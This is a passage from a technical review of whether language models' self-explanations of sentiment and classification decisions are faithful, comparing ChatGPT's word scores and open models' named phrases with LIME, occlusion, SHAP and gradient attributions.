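Huang and colleagues also used Krishna and colleagues' measures to compare ChatGPT's scores, occlusion and LIME in pairs under both prompts. They plotted the values in a chart and described the disagreement as high for every pair. Occlusion and LIME disagreed strongly even with each other, which limits how much their disagreement with ChatGPT's scores counts against those scores.

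The researchers were struck that the explanations for ChatGPT disagreed with each other yet scored about equally well on the deletion tests. In earlier work on ordinary classifiers, explanations that disagreed had usually also differed in faithfulness, so one could be wrong and another right.

Huang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The tests may be too weak to separate good explanations from bad ones, or all three explanations may be mediocre. If all three are mediocre, a much better explanation might exist, and it would differ from all of them.

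Researchers could look for that better explanation with the search method that Zhou and Shah used on RoBERTa. It builds an order one word at a time, trying each remaining word in the next position and keeping the partial orders that score best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Zhou and Shah found little benefit in keeping more than ten partial orders at each step. Keeping ten takes at most about 3,100 calls to the model for an 18-word review, or between five and six hours at the speed of the LIME experiment. The three explanations would look mediocre if the search found an order that did far better. If even the best order did only a little better, the tests could barely distinguish between explanations on ChatGPT.

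Another possible reason is that some words are redundant. If either "brilliant" or "superb" alone is enough to keep a review's label, an explanation that ranks "brilliant" first would do as well on a deletion test as one that ranks "superb" first, and both would be partly right about the model.

### Rounded scores

The reviews averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used only 2.72 distinct scores per review with the explain-then-predict prompt and 5.69 with the other prompt. Huang and colleagues attribute the small number of distinct scores to training on human feedback, since people would not give a word a score of 0.6423. They suggest that less precise scores might be easier for people to understand, but they did not test this. When they gave ChatGPT worked examples with more precise scores, its own scores became less round, though it copied some from the examples.

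Because ChatGPT used few distinct scores, many words tied. Another review in the study praises Ford for his "wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier" and says that he deserves to be remembered when the Oscars come round. Under the explain-then-predict prompt, ChatGPT gave "wonderful" a score of 1. It gave "Ford", "deserves", "remembered", "crafting" and "portrait" 0.5 each, and "conflicted" −0.5. Ranked by magnitude, "wonderful" comes first and the other six words tie for second and third place. Breaking that tie at random twice gives two top-three lists that share only 56% of their words on average, so even an identical explanation would appear to disagree with ChatGPT's.

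The occlusion scores had even more ties. Under the explain-then-predict prompt, 82.6% of words had an occlusion score of exactly 0, or about 15 words in an 18-word review, compared with 54.5%, or about 10 words, under the predict-then-explain prompt. Explain-then-predict therefore left only about three words with any effect in a review of that length, and a top-three list would include nearly all of them. If fewer than three words had an effect, the list would have to include some chosen at random.

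Huang and colleagues think ChatGPT, like a human reader, filled in missing words or ignored the gaps as if they were typing errors. They also point out that a person could not say exactly how much one word in a twenty-word sentence affected their opinion. In both explanations, the stable confidence is a sign that ChatGPT's judgement stayed the same. The researchers did not compare ChatGPT with a version trained without human feedback, partly because companies seldom release such models.

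The model's judgement may also have changed without changing the number it wrote. Suppose its internal probability of a positive label is 0.93 for a full review and 0.86 without "superb". If it rounds its confidence to the nearest tenth, it will write 0.9 both times. The word would get an occlusion score of 0 even though removing it lowered the probability by 0.07. Without access to these probabilities, the researchers could not tell whether a zero meant no effect or a small one.

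Newer models also tend to report high confidence. In *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment* (2026), several models judged how people felt about a product and rated their own confidence. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reported high confidence 84% of the time, and Claude 3.5 did so 62% of the time. If a model usually gives different texts the same confidence rating, removing one word is unlikely to change it.

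### What rounding does to the deletion tests

The two tests that delete single words are affected most. Removing the top word flipped the label in 7% to 18% of ChatGPT's cases, depending on the prompt and the explanation, compared with about 25% for RoBERTa, according to Huang and colleagues. So in most reviews, all three explanations got the same result on this test because none of their top words flipped the label when removed.

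Tests that remove several words are affected too. If the first few deletions leave the confidence unchanged, ranking the most important words first doesn't improve an explanation's score. In the "family-oriented" review, the confidence stayed at 0.80 while the researchers deleted "family-oriented" and then "fantasy-adventure". Swapping those two words in the ranking would probably not have changed the explanation's comprehensiveness. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the tests were too weak.

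Chan and colleagues propose checking such tests on a simple model whose correct word scores are known, such as a linear regression. Researchers could use this idea to measure the effect of rounding, by rounding the regression's output to the nearest tenth and seeing how often the correct scores still do better than random ones on the tests.

The deletion rank correlations are harder to explain. Occlusion should get a 1, but it got 0.00 under one prompt and −0.02 under the other. Random tie-breaking, which Huang and colleagues blame, would not normally lower the correlation so far. If 15 words in an 18-word review have a score of 0, two rankings that break the ties at random have an average correlation of 0.42. With ten zeros, the average is between 0.74 and 0.83.

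Something other than ties probably affected these figures, perhaps an error in the calculation. Reviews in which no deletion changes the confidence would lower the overall average, since their rankings are random. But for the average to be 0, almost every review would have to be fully tied, so that deleting a full stop changed the confidence exactly as much as deleting "wonderful". That is implausible under the predict-then-explain prompt, where almost half of all deletions changed the confidence. The results for LIME and ChatGPT's own scores in the same column therefore deserve little weight.

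### Did ChatGPT report causes or rate words?

In the explain-then-predict prompt, the researchers asked ChatGPT to rate "the importance of each word" on a scale from negative to positive sentiment. They didn't say what the word should be important to, and ChatGPT had not yet chosen a label, so rating how positive each word sounds would be a reasonable answer. In the predict-then-explain prompt, they asked how important each word was "to your classification", which is closer to a question about causes, but they kept the same scale.

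The published examples suggest that ChatGPT's scores measured different things under the two prompts. In the review of Ford's performance, it gave "conflicted" −0.5 under the explain-then-predict prompt and 0.8 under the predict-then-explain prompt. The first score fits a rating of how pleasant the word sounds, and the second fits a rating of its importance to a favourable review.

Under the predict-then-explain prompt, ChatGPT also gave a negative label to the review "Even die-hard fans of Japanese animation will find this one a challenge." It gave no word a score below 0, and it scored "animation" 0.6, "Japanese" 0.5 and "challenge" 0.4. If the scores measured sentiment, the review would contain no negative words. They are also hard to believe as measures of importance, because "animation" would then be the main reason for the negative label.

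In one example from the explain-then-predict prompt, ChatGPT's scores look more like ratings of individual words. The negative review of the film whose star spends all of it in a coma begins "It's never a good sign", and ChatGPT gave "good" 0.8, its highest score for any word in the review. Although the word is positive on its own, the phrase "never a good sign" is a complaint. Deleting "good" would show whether it made ChatGPT more favourable to the film.

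This weakens the study as evidence about self-knowledge. If ChatGPT was rating the sentiment of words, its scores would differ from occlusion even if it could have reported the causes of its decision accurately. Rating sentiment would also explain why its scores did reasonably well on some tests, since strongly positive and negative words often affect a sentiment label. The study has no control in which ChatGPT rates the sentiment of each word without classifying the review. If those ratings matched its explanation, the explanation would contain no sign of special knowledge about the decision.

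In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) worded the request differently, asking for the most important words "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined". The model's answer is then a claim about the effect of removing those words, which a deletion test can check directly. A model can still answer by picking out emotional words, but the answer is wrong if the model can classify the text without them.

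### What does the stated confidence measure?

There is also some doubt about the number used in every test. The researchers asked ChatGPT for its "confidence in the score you chose", meaning its confidence in the label, whether positive or negative. ChatGPT labelled the coma review negative with a confidence of 0.7. But the label-flip formula counts any number above 0.5 as positive, so it would treat that review as positive. It would also miss a change from a positive to a negative label if the confidence was 0.8 both times.

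Huang and colleagues may have converted the numbers by subtracting the confidence from 1 whenever the label was negative, which would give the coma review 0.3. They do not describe this step, but some of their results suggest it. One of their sample predictions is a value of 0.00 for a review that calls a film "a hideous, confusing spectacle". That makes sense as a measure of positivity, but as a confidence score it would mean that ChatGPT reported zero confidence in its own label.

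The accuracy figures support the same interpretation. The researchers write that they used the number to calculate accuracy. If that number was the raw confidence, and it was usually above 0.5, nearly every review would have counted as positive. An accuracy of 85% to 88% would then require roughly that share of the sample to be positive. Another sample prediction, a value of 0.70 for a review complaining that a "story flattens instead of sharpens", is less clear. ChatGPT could have been 70% confident that the review was negative, or it could have mistakenly labelled it positive. It may also have used the scale inconsistently.

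Conversion would fix the flip test but could create a problem for the other tests. *ERASER* defines comprehensiveness by the probability of the label that the model originally chose, so removing the right words from a negative review should lower the probability of the negative label. The formulas in the ChatGPT study use the same output for every review. If that output measures positivity, the "hideous" review starts at 0.00 and cannot go lower, so no explanation of it could have a comprehensiveness above 0, even if it correctly named "hideous" as the decisive word.

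Sufficiency has the opposite problem. Keeping only a few words of the "hideous" review can leave the output at 0 or raise it, so its sufficiency can never be above 0, and lower scores are better. Every explanation of this review would do badly on the first test and well on sufficiency, whichever words it ranked highest. If the researchers applied the formulas as printed to converted numbers, firmly negative reviews would have pulled the three methods' averages closer together. Reversing the output for negative reviews would avoid this, but the study does not mention doing so.

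Madsen and colleagues considered confidence-based tests impractical for models that offer only text output and often refuse to answer when information is missing, so they based their test on the refusals. They replaced the words listed in the model's explanation with a redaction marker, then asked for the label again in a new session, allowing "unknown" as an answer. The explanation passed if the model could no longer classify the text. This test needs no confidence score, so it isn't affected by rounding or by what the confidence scale means. But each explanation can only pass or fail, and the result depends on whether the model treats the redaction marker as missing text. They tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, not ChatGPT.

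## Do the attribution methods agree any better with one another?

Attribution methods often disagree with one another too. LIME, SHAP and gradients usually give noticeably different word rankings for the same decision, and Huang and colleagues found similar disagreement between LIME and occlusion on ChatGPT. Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, so it doesn't show that any of them is wrong. Even if self-explanations disagree with LIME no more than occlusion does, they aren't necessarily as good as the attribution methods.

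### Agreement on earlier classifiers

Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, to sort news sentences by topic. They explained its predictions with LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods: the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the plain gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input. Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on their top 11 words. Chance would give about 0.02 for a sentence of average length (44 words). Feature agreement was higher, reaching 0.61 for the plain gradient and gradient × input, compared with 0.25 by chance. Over all the words in a sentence, LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were 0.4 to 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's were 0.2 to 0.4.

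Gradient methods can disagree with one another. On the data about criminal reoffending, for every type of model the researchers trained, gradient × input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the plain gradient disagreed with both. The plain gradient gives credit to a feature with a value of zero if the model is sensitive to it, but gradient × input never does.

Agreement also depends on what the methods score. To explain the image classifier ResNet-18, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored the same large patches of each photograph, and their rank correlation was 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

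In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) tested attribution methods on two networks, using 500 texts from each of five datasets. The networks were a BiLSTM, which is an LSTM that reads in both directions, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. BERT and today's chatbots are transformers, networks that use attention weights to set how much each token draws on the others. The methods were LIME, integrated gradients, two versions of SHAP, attention weights, and DeepLIFT, which compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity on a reference input.

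They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, tau is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Excluding comparisons with attention, the average tau was 0.43 on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. On average, two methods therefore ordered about 71% of word pairs the same way on the BiLSTM and about 55% on DistilBERT, compared with 50% by chance. The averages also exclude comparisons between a method and the version of SHAP built on it, since those two agree partly because they share an algorithm.

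The table gives tau for SST-2 and SNLI. SST-2 consists of film reviews and is a two-label version of the collection that the ChatGPT study used. In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

| Pair of methods | BiLSTM, reviews | DistilBERT, reviews | BiLSTM, SNLI | DistilBERT, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
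| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Attention and LIME | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

The biggest change is between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on film reviews, where tau fell from 0.87 to 0.05 from one network to the other, even though the two networks were almost equally accurate on these reviews, at 83% and 84%. Even the two versions of SHAP, one built on integrated gradients and the other on DeepLIFT, had an average tau of only 0.28 across both networks. A finding that a self-explanation disagrees with SHAP may therefore depend on which version the researchers used.

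Some of the disagreement is over which word within a phrase is important. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, applied six attribution methods to a DistilBERT model trained on e-SNLI. In one example of 13 tokens, no two methods gave the same top four, and 12 of the tokens appeared in at least one method's top four. But most methods included at least one token from "are standing" and one from "are unloading", and differed in which token they included from each phrase.

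Kamp and colleagues also found that the methods rank different kinds of words highly. Integrated gradients, gradient × input and a combination of the two gave punctuation marks about a tenth of the top four places. They doubt that DistilBERT relied on punctuation, since nearly every text in the dataset is two sentences that each end in a full stop. They suggest that some methods locate the important part of a sentence without picking out the exact word.

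Agreement rose when the researchers compared phrases instead of tokens. Some of that rise is expected, because the average text had 24 tokens but only 15 phrases, and random choices from a shorter list overlap more. Agreement also rose when they let the number of selected tokens vary from text to text by counting only those that scored above their neighbours and the text's average. The same adjustments could help when comparing self-explanations with attribution methods, since a model that names "unloading" and a method that picks "are" may be selecting parts of the same phrase.

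### Measurements since chatbots

More recent studies also find disagreement, but their measures are hard to compare with the earlier ones. Admoni and colleagues used LIME and a form of integrated gradients to rank written explanations for 10,880 commonsense questions. The two methods ranked the same explanation first only about 20% of the time, though their top threes often overlapped. The researchers call this moderate agreement, but if each question had five explanations, as in their experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, it may be no better than chance, because two random rankings of five items share a first choice 20% of the time and their top threes always share at least one item.

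*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), which tests attribution methods on Llama, gives examples of the words each method ranks in its top 10%. In a positive review, a method called Grad-ELLM selected "engrossing" and "never boring", while the attention and gradient methods selected fewer of the main cues. In a negative review, some methods selected isolated words such as "positive" and missed the phrase that expressed the criticism. A few examples can't show how often the methods disagree, but they show the same kind of disagreement that researchers found on smaller models.

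Agreement can vary within one model, depending on how clear the text is. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) applied SHAP, LIME, occlusion and two gradient methods to DeBERTa-v3, a successor to BERT and not a chatbot, as it sorted medical abstracts into five categories. The paper compared the methods' top 20 tokens using the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 20 that share 10 tokens have an index of 10/30, or 0.33.

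The methods agreed well on clearly defined diagnoses and much less on ambiguous ones, where the model also made more mistakes. A clear abstract may contain a few words that determine the label, which any reasonable method would find. If the same is true of film reviews, the methods would agree more on enthusiastic or scathing reviews than on mixed ones. A study that reports only average agreement could miss this difference.

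Attribution methods can also agree fairly well. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 internal features of a network that processed film reviews, rather than the words in the reviews. SHAP and two gradient methods had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. The weights of a small classifier trained on those features were almost unrelated to all three, with correlations of 0.04 or less. Weights are also used to measure importance, but a large weight has little effect on a decision if the feature is inactive.

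### How two correct methods can reverse a ranking

Disagreement doesn't require an error. Suppose a classifier's output depends on three words in a review:

f = 0.8 × (A or B) + 0.2 × C

"A or B" is 1 if the review contains "brilliant", "superb" or both, and 0 otherwise. C is 1 if it contains "funny". The output is 1.0 for a review with all three words.

Deleting either "brilliant" or "superb" alone leaves the output at 1.0, because the other word remains. Deleting only "funny" lowers it to 0.8. The occlusion scores are therefore 0 for both "brilliant" and "superb" and 0.2 for "funny".

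In the Shapley calculation, whichever of "brilliant" and "superb" is added first contributes 0.8 and the other contributes nothing, so each averages 0.4. "Funny" always contributes 0.2. It ranks first under occlusion and last under Shapley, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −1.

Both calculations are exact. Occlusion gives the effect of deleting one word from the finished review, and the Shapley values divide the output of 1.0 among the three words. A model asked which word mattered most could answer "funny" or "brilliant", and either answer would match one method and contradict the other.

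Gradient methods can disagree in the same way. If each word's presence can vary smoothly from 0 to 1, "A or B" can be replaced with A + B − AB, which gives the same results when A and B are each 0 or 1. When all three words are fully present, the gradient is 0 for A and B, so gradient × input gives the same scores as occlusion. Integrated gradients, starting from a text with no words, gives the Shapley values.

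LIME can produce either ranking, depending on its settings. Suppose it uses all eight possible copies of the review and multiplies a copy's weight by q for each missing word. The regression then gives "funny" 0.2 and each of the other two words

0.8 × q / (1 + q)

If q is 1, all copies count equally and the scores are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. As q approaches 0, the copies with one word missing dominate, and the scores approach those of occlusion. The order reverses at q = 1/3. Two researchers could therefore run LIME correctly on the same review and report opposite rankings because they chose different weights.

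### Baselines, sampling and missing words

Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many disagreements to such choices, which studies often leave unstated, in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They argue that disagreement is evidence about the methods only if the methods use the same definition of an absent feature, the same baseline and the same kind of altered inputs, because methods that differ in these would be expected to disagree anyway.

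Changing the baseline can reverse a ranking even in a simple model. Suppose a model returns 2u + v, and both features are 1. Measured from a baseline of zero, u gets a score of 2 and v gets 1. If the baseline is instead an average input in which u is 0.9 and v is 0, u gets 0.2 and v still 1. The first scores measure how much each feature raises the output above zero, and the second how much each raises it above average. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which switching integrated gradients from a zero baseline to an average one flipped the sign of most features' scores.

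Random sampling also causes some of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it. Krishna and colleagues either ran the sampling methods until more samples made little difference, or used many more samples than earlier work recommended. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, as Neely and colleagues used them, don't sample, but the tau between them was only 0.05 for DistilBERT on film reviews.

LIME can be very unstable when researchers use too few samples. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) compared scores for speech models across random seeds, which set the random choices in an experiment. When the methods scored very short slices of audio, LIME's scores from different seeds usually agreed barely more than shuffled scores did. Integrated gradients was generally the most consistent, with a median agreement of about 0.7 in its best case. A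 recording has many more slices than a film review has words, so LIME is probably more stable on reviews.

Even a single method can rank words differently when the model changes slightly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) tested ten versions of a language model, each with slightly altered weights, and ranked the tokens in ten sentences by the attention they received. The rankings from different versions had an average correlation of 0.64. The paper attributes the instability to neighbouring words that carry overlapping information, such as "very" and "good". Given this instability, researchers shouldn't expect two different methods to agree perfectly.

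The way a method represents a missing word can also change its ranking. *LIME-LLM* (2026) replaces LIME's deletions with fluent substitutes written by a language model. On SST-2, a word that people had marked had a 0.68 probability of outranking an unmarked one, reported as 34% higher than with ordinary LIME. Ordinary LIME therefore scored about 0.51, where chance is 0.50. The size of the change shows how much LIME's results can depend on how it removes words, whether or not the new ranking is more faithful.

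Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a substitute. They average the probability of the model's response over every token that could have stood in that position, giving more weight to tokens that fit the context. The score is

A = log [ P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

If the rest of the prompt makes a token almost certain, treating it as unknown changes little, so its averaged score is close to 0. An example is "Francisco" in "San Francisco", in a prompt where no other city is plausible. Deleting the word could still change the output considerably, because it leaves an incomplete name. The averaged score measures the information the token adds to its context, while the deletion score measures the effect of a shorter and possibly ungrammatical text.

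Before researchers report that two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both explain the same output and score the same units, comparing their baselines and definitions of absence, and testing each against a more thorough run of itself. In the ChatGPT study, occlusion and LIME both explained the stated confidence and scored the same words. But occlusion removed one word at a time while LIME removed many at once, and LIME used far fewer altered copies of the text than usual. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

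### What does equal disagreement show?

Even if self-explanations disagree with LIME no more than occlusion does, they may not be as good as occlusion, because the same pattern can arise in at least three ways.

First, the methods may measure different quantities. In the example with "brilliant", "superb" and "funny", occlusion and the Shapley values are both exact, yet they disagree completely. A self-explanation that put "funny" first because it was the shortest word would match occlusion by luck and disagree just as completely with the Shapley values. The level of disagreement would therefore not show how the model produced the explanation.

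Second, the methods may all be noisy measurements of one quantity. Random errors lower the correlation between two measurements according to the attenuation formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Reliability is the correlation between two independent runs of the same measurement. Suppose LIME and occlusion would correlate at 0.9 without random error, but LIME has a reliability of 0.3 and occlusion 0.5. The observed correlation would be 0.9 × √(0.3 × 0.5), or about 0.35. Someone who saw only that figure would underestimate how much the methods agree.

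The formula also shows that two methods can have the same observed correlation with LIME even when one is much closer to what LIME is meant to measure. If the self-explanation also correlates with LIME at 0.35 but has a reliability of 0.9, its correlation with LIME without random error would be 0.35 / √0.27, or about 0.67, compared with 0.9 for occlusion.

Researchers can test how much of the disagreement between methods comes from noise by repeating each measurement and correcting the correlation for noise. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) did this in another field, for methods that rank language models by persuasiveness. Among the eight methods that were reliable enough, the average correlation was 0.25, and the correction raised it only to 0.29, so noise explained little of their disagreement.

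This correction would be harder to apply to ChatGPT. At a temperature of 0, repeating the same request should give nearly the same rounded confidence, so occlusion would appear highly reliable even if rounding hid small effects. Researchers would instead need to vary something harmless, such as the wording of the instructions, and see how much the scores changed. LIME's reliability is easier to measure because a second run can draw a different set of copies.

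In the third case, one explanation is right and the rest are wrong. Suppose occlusion, LIME and a self-explanation all correlate with one another at 0.3. Any one of them could be a perfect account of the model, and the other two would then each correlate with the truth at 0.3. Two such sets of scores can have any correlation with each other from −0.82 to 1, so 0.3 is possible. The three correlations are not enough to tell which explanation is correct, or whether any of them is.

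In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights do not explain a model's decisions, partly because the weights disagreed with established methods. Neely and colleagues reject this kind of comparison. They reply that, by this standard, at most one of the methods in their own study could be close to ideal. They think several rankings may be equally faithful, since each captures only part of what a model does. For example, if two words together create a contradiction between sentences, there may be no fact about which word matters more. They conclude that researchers can use rank correlation to grade a method only when they already know the correct ranking.

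By the same argument, the low agreement between LIME and occlusion doesn't vindicate ChatGPT's scores.

### A scorer with no access to the model

To find out whether a self-explanation contains any information about the model, researchers need to compare it with a scorer that has no access to the model. For film reviews, this could be a sentiment lexicon, a list that gives each word a fixed rating. Researchers would use the lexicon to score the words in the same reviews, then measure how well those scores agree with LIME and occlusion. If the lexicon agreed with them as well as ChatGPT did, knowing which words sound positive or negative would be enough to explain ChatGPT's agreement.

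A lexicon ignores context, so ChatGPT could outperform it just by interpreting "never a good sign" as a complaint. Another language model would be a stricter control. Researchers could show it the review and ChatGPT's label, and ask which words probably led to that label. ChatGPT's own answer would be evidence of special access only if it matched the attribution scores better than the other model's did.

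Huang and colleagues used neither control. Some recent studies include part of one. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* uses a sentiment lexicon to test whether the network's internal features just detect emotional words, and a classifier that only counts words to test how much accuracy the features add on SST-2. These controls could show whether spotting words is enough for the task, but they don't measure how well a lexicon matches a model's attribution scores.

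In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), models and human readers each named a fifth of the sentences in a document. Two of the models shared 62% of their choices, compared with 42% expected from the position and length of the sentences. Two readers shared 29%, compared with 25% expected. That pair of models was unusually close, but the median agreement across all 153 pairs of models was still 9 percentage points above the expected level, more than double the 4 points for readers. Models can therefore make similar choices without access to one another. The same could happen when they name important words, which is why comparing with a second model matters.

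*LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) compares a language model's ranking of features in clinical tables with SHAP scores for a different model, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Kendall's tau was −0.54 when the language model had no examples and 0.62 when the prompt included both worked examples and the SHAP results. The negative figure doesn't necessarily mean the rankings were opposite, because the study ranked any feature missing from a list just below the last one listed. Under this rule, two five-item lists with nothing in common would get a tau of about −0.7, using the usual correction for ties. To serve as a control, the study would also need attribution scores for the language model itself, to test whether its ranking matched its own behaviour better than XGBoost's.

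Film reviews are poorly suited to the control because a lexicon will often pick the words that drive the label. Training a model to rely on a planted cue, as in a procedure by Bastings and colleagues that Sarpong and Commey describe, would distinguish the explanations better. A lexicon would give a meaningless cue word no score, and another language model would have no reason to choose it. If the trained model named the cue, its answer would therefore contain information that neither the lexicon nor the other model could provide.

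## In open models, do self-explanations follow gradients or human judgement?

In the small open models that researchers have tested, self-explanations follow human judgement more closely than they follow gradients. Randl and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Google's Gemma which phrases had influenced their labels. On film reviews, the phrases they named did not correlate with any of three gradient-based scores. On food recalls, the phrases correlated with gradient × input in all three models, but probably only because one or two words made the answer obvious.

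With open weights, researchers can calculate gradients for the same decision the model is explaining, so small effects don't disappear as they did in ChatGPT's rounded confidence. But they need enough hardware to run the model themselves. Randl and colleagues had to modify the models' code to extract gradients and attention, and they could not use models larger than 8 billion parameters.

### Food recalls and film reviews

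The researchers chose two tasks that differ in how much of the text matters. In one, the models sorted 200 titles of official food recalls into six types of hazard, including biological contamination, allergens and foreign bodies. The titles averaged 95 characters, and only one or two words in each, such as "salmonella", gave the reason for the recall. Experts had marked those words. In the other, the models labelled 200 snippets of film reviews positive or negative. The snippets averaged 344 characters and contained up to six passages that people had marked as evidence.

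Gemma 1.1 2B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Llama 3 8B each gave a label and then named the most important phrases. The researchers asked for phrases because they thought language models were not designed to write a numerical score for every token. They requested as many phrases as people had marked in that text, which may have slightly increased the models' agreement with the human rationales.

They compared the phrases with three calculated scores. One was gradient × input. Another, AGrad, uses attention weights, which a transformer calculates in several parallel sets called heads. It multiplies each weight in the last layer by its gradient and averages over the H heads:

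AGrad(j) = 1/H × Σ over h of A_h(j) × ∂f/∂A_h(j)

where A_h(j) is the weight that head h gives to token j. The researchers devised the third method, IGrad, themselves. It reverses the usual gradient calculation, estimating what change in the input would produce a given change in the output.

The researchers calculated a Pearson correlation for each text and plotted the spread without reporting averages, so the table shows which explanations were related but gives no single figure for how strongly.

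| Comparison | Food recalls | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation and human rationale | Positive | Varied from an exact match to no overlap |
| Self-explanation and gradient × input | Positive | None |
| Self-explanation and AGrad | Positive for Llama 3 only | None |
| Self-explanation and IGrad | No clear correlation | None |
| Human rationale and gradient × input | Positive | None |
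| Human rationale and AGrad | Positive for Llama 3 only | None |
| Human rationale and IGrad | No clear correlation | None |

Each method correlated with the models' phrases only where it also correlated with the human rationales.

Near-zero gradients probably don't explain the lack of correlation on film reviews. Gemma 7B and Llama 3 had gradients large enough for the researchers to rule this out. Gemma 2B's gradients were close to zero on both tasks, but its gradient × input scores still correlated with its phrases on food recalls.

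Turning phrases into scores may explain part of the difference between the tasks. Suppose a gradient method puts its whole score on one token inside the phrase the model named. If the phrase covers 2 of the 20 tokens in a recall title, the Pearson correlation is 0.69. If it covers 10 of the 75 tokens in a review, the correlation is only 0.30. Randl and colleagues acknowledge that the different formats may have contributed. But this effect alone would still leave some correlation on reviews, and they found none.

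### Masking the named words

The researchers then masked a fifth of each text's tokens at a time and checked whether the label changed. They did this twice, starting once with the highest-ranked tokens and once with the lowest-ranked. If a ranking is faithful, the label should change early in the first case and late in the second.

On food recalls, masking the highest-ranked tokens changed many labels early, whichever explanation supplied the ranking. Only Llama 3 tended to keep its label when the lowest-ranked tokens were masked first. Across the three models, the self-explanations, the human rationales and IGrad did best. IGrad's success is surprising because its scores had no clear correlation with either of the others. An explanation's result on this test had no clear connection to its correlation with other explanations. Similarly, ChatGPT's explanations had done about equally well on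 deletion tests even though they disagreed with one another.

On film reviews, the human rationales were among the best explanations for Gemma 7B and Llama 3, while the models' own phrases did about as well as the gradient methods. The lack of correlation with gradients is therefore weaker evidence against the self-explanations. The words people marked did affect the label, yet the gradient scores did not correlate with those words either. The gradient methods may have been poor at finding the important words in longer texts.

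The results also depend on how each model responds to a fully masked text. Gemma 2B labelled every fully masked recall title "biological". It had given 30% of the original titles that label, so masking everything could change at most 70% of its labels. Gemma 7B labelled 92% of the fully masked titles "foreign bodies". In 83% of cases, Llama 3 replied that the text was missing. On reviews, which had only two labels, masking the whole text changed the label about half the time.

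The self-explanations and human rationales did better than the gradient methods when the lowest-ranked tokens were removed first. Randl and colleagues warn that this doesn't necessarily make them more faithful. Gradient and attention methods often rank punctuation highly because a model needs it to process the sentence, even if it has little to do with the label. Brandl and Eberle likewise found that attribution methods emphasise structural and formatting tokens. They still concluded that the gradient methods were no more faithful, whereas Fayyaz and colleagues found attribution more faithful than prompting.

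### A common cause

Randl and colleagues argue that self-explanations and gradients can correlate without any direct connection between them. For example, if a recall title mentions salmonella, the gradient method scores "salmonella" highly because the label depends on it. The model names the same word because, in the text it was trained on, people give salmonella as the reason for recalls. The explanations match, but the model didn't need information about its own processing to choose the word. The researchers describe such self-explanations as the most probable explanations given the model's training data.

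Many words in a film review could support its label, and the words a reader would quote may differ from those the network is most sensitive to. A model that imitates readers would then match the human rationales on some reviews but would not match the gradients on any, which is roughly what the researchers found.

The common-cause reading also makes a numerical prediction. Let S be the self-explanation, G the gradient scores and H the human rationale. If S and G are related only through H, their correlation should be

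r(S, G) = r(S, H) × r(H, G)

For example, if the self-explanation correlates with the human rationale at 0.7 and the gradient scores do so at 0.4, the self-explanation and the gradient scores should correlate at 0.28. A partial correlation measures what is left after accounting for H:

r(S, G | H) = [r(S, G) − r(S, H) × r(H, G)] / √[(1 − r(S, H)²) × (1 − r(H, G)²)]

The partial correlation is 0 if the observed correlation is 0.28, and 0.34 if the observed correlation is 0.5. The paper doesn't report this calculation, though the researchers had all three sets of scores. A result near 0 would support their reading. A positive result would be harder to interpret, because the self-explanation and the gradient might both highlight another obvious word, such as "contaminated", that the experts had not marked.

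Wrong labels could also help show whether self-explanations follow gradients or human judgement. When a model labels a text correctly, the words that justify the label are often also the words that led to it. When the label is wrong, a model that imitates people may still name the evidence for the correct label. The food recalls would suit this test because the models did badly on them, with macro F1 scores (an average over the six hazard types) of 0.30 to 0.36, compared with 0.89 to 0.95 on film reviews. But the researchers did not compare explanations of correct and incorrect labels.

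*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison. It asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether two records described the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops, and to give importance scores. With two of the three prompts, Claude's scores did much better on a deletion test when its answer was correct than when it was wrong, as the common-cause reading predicts. The gap was small for GPT-5 and Llama.

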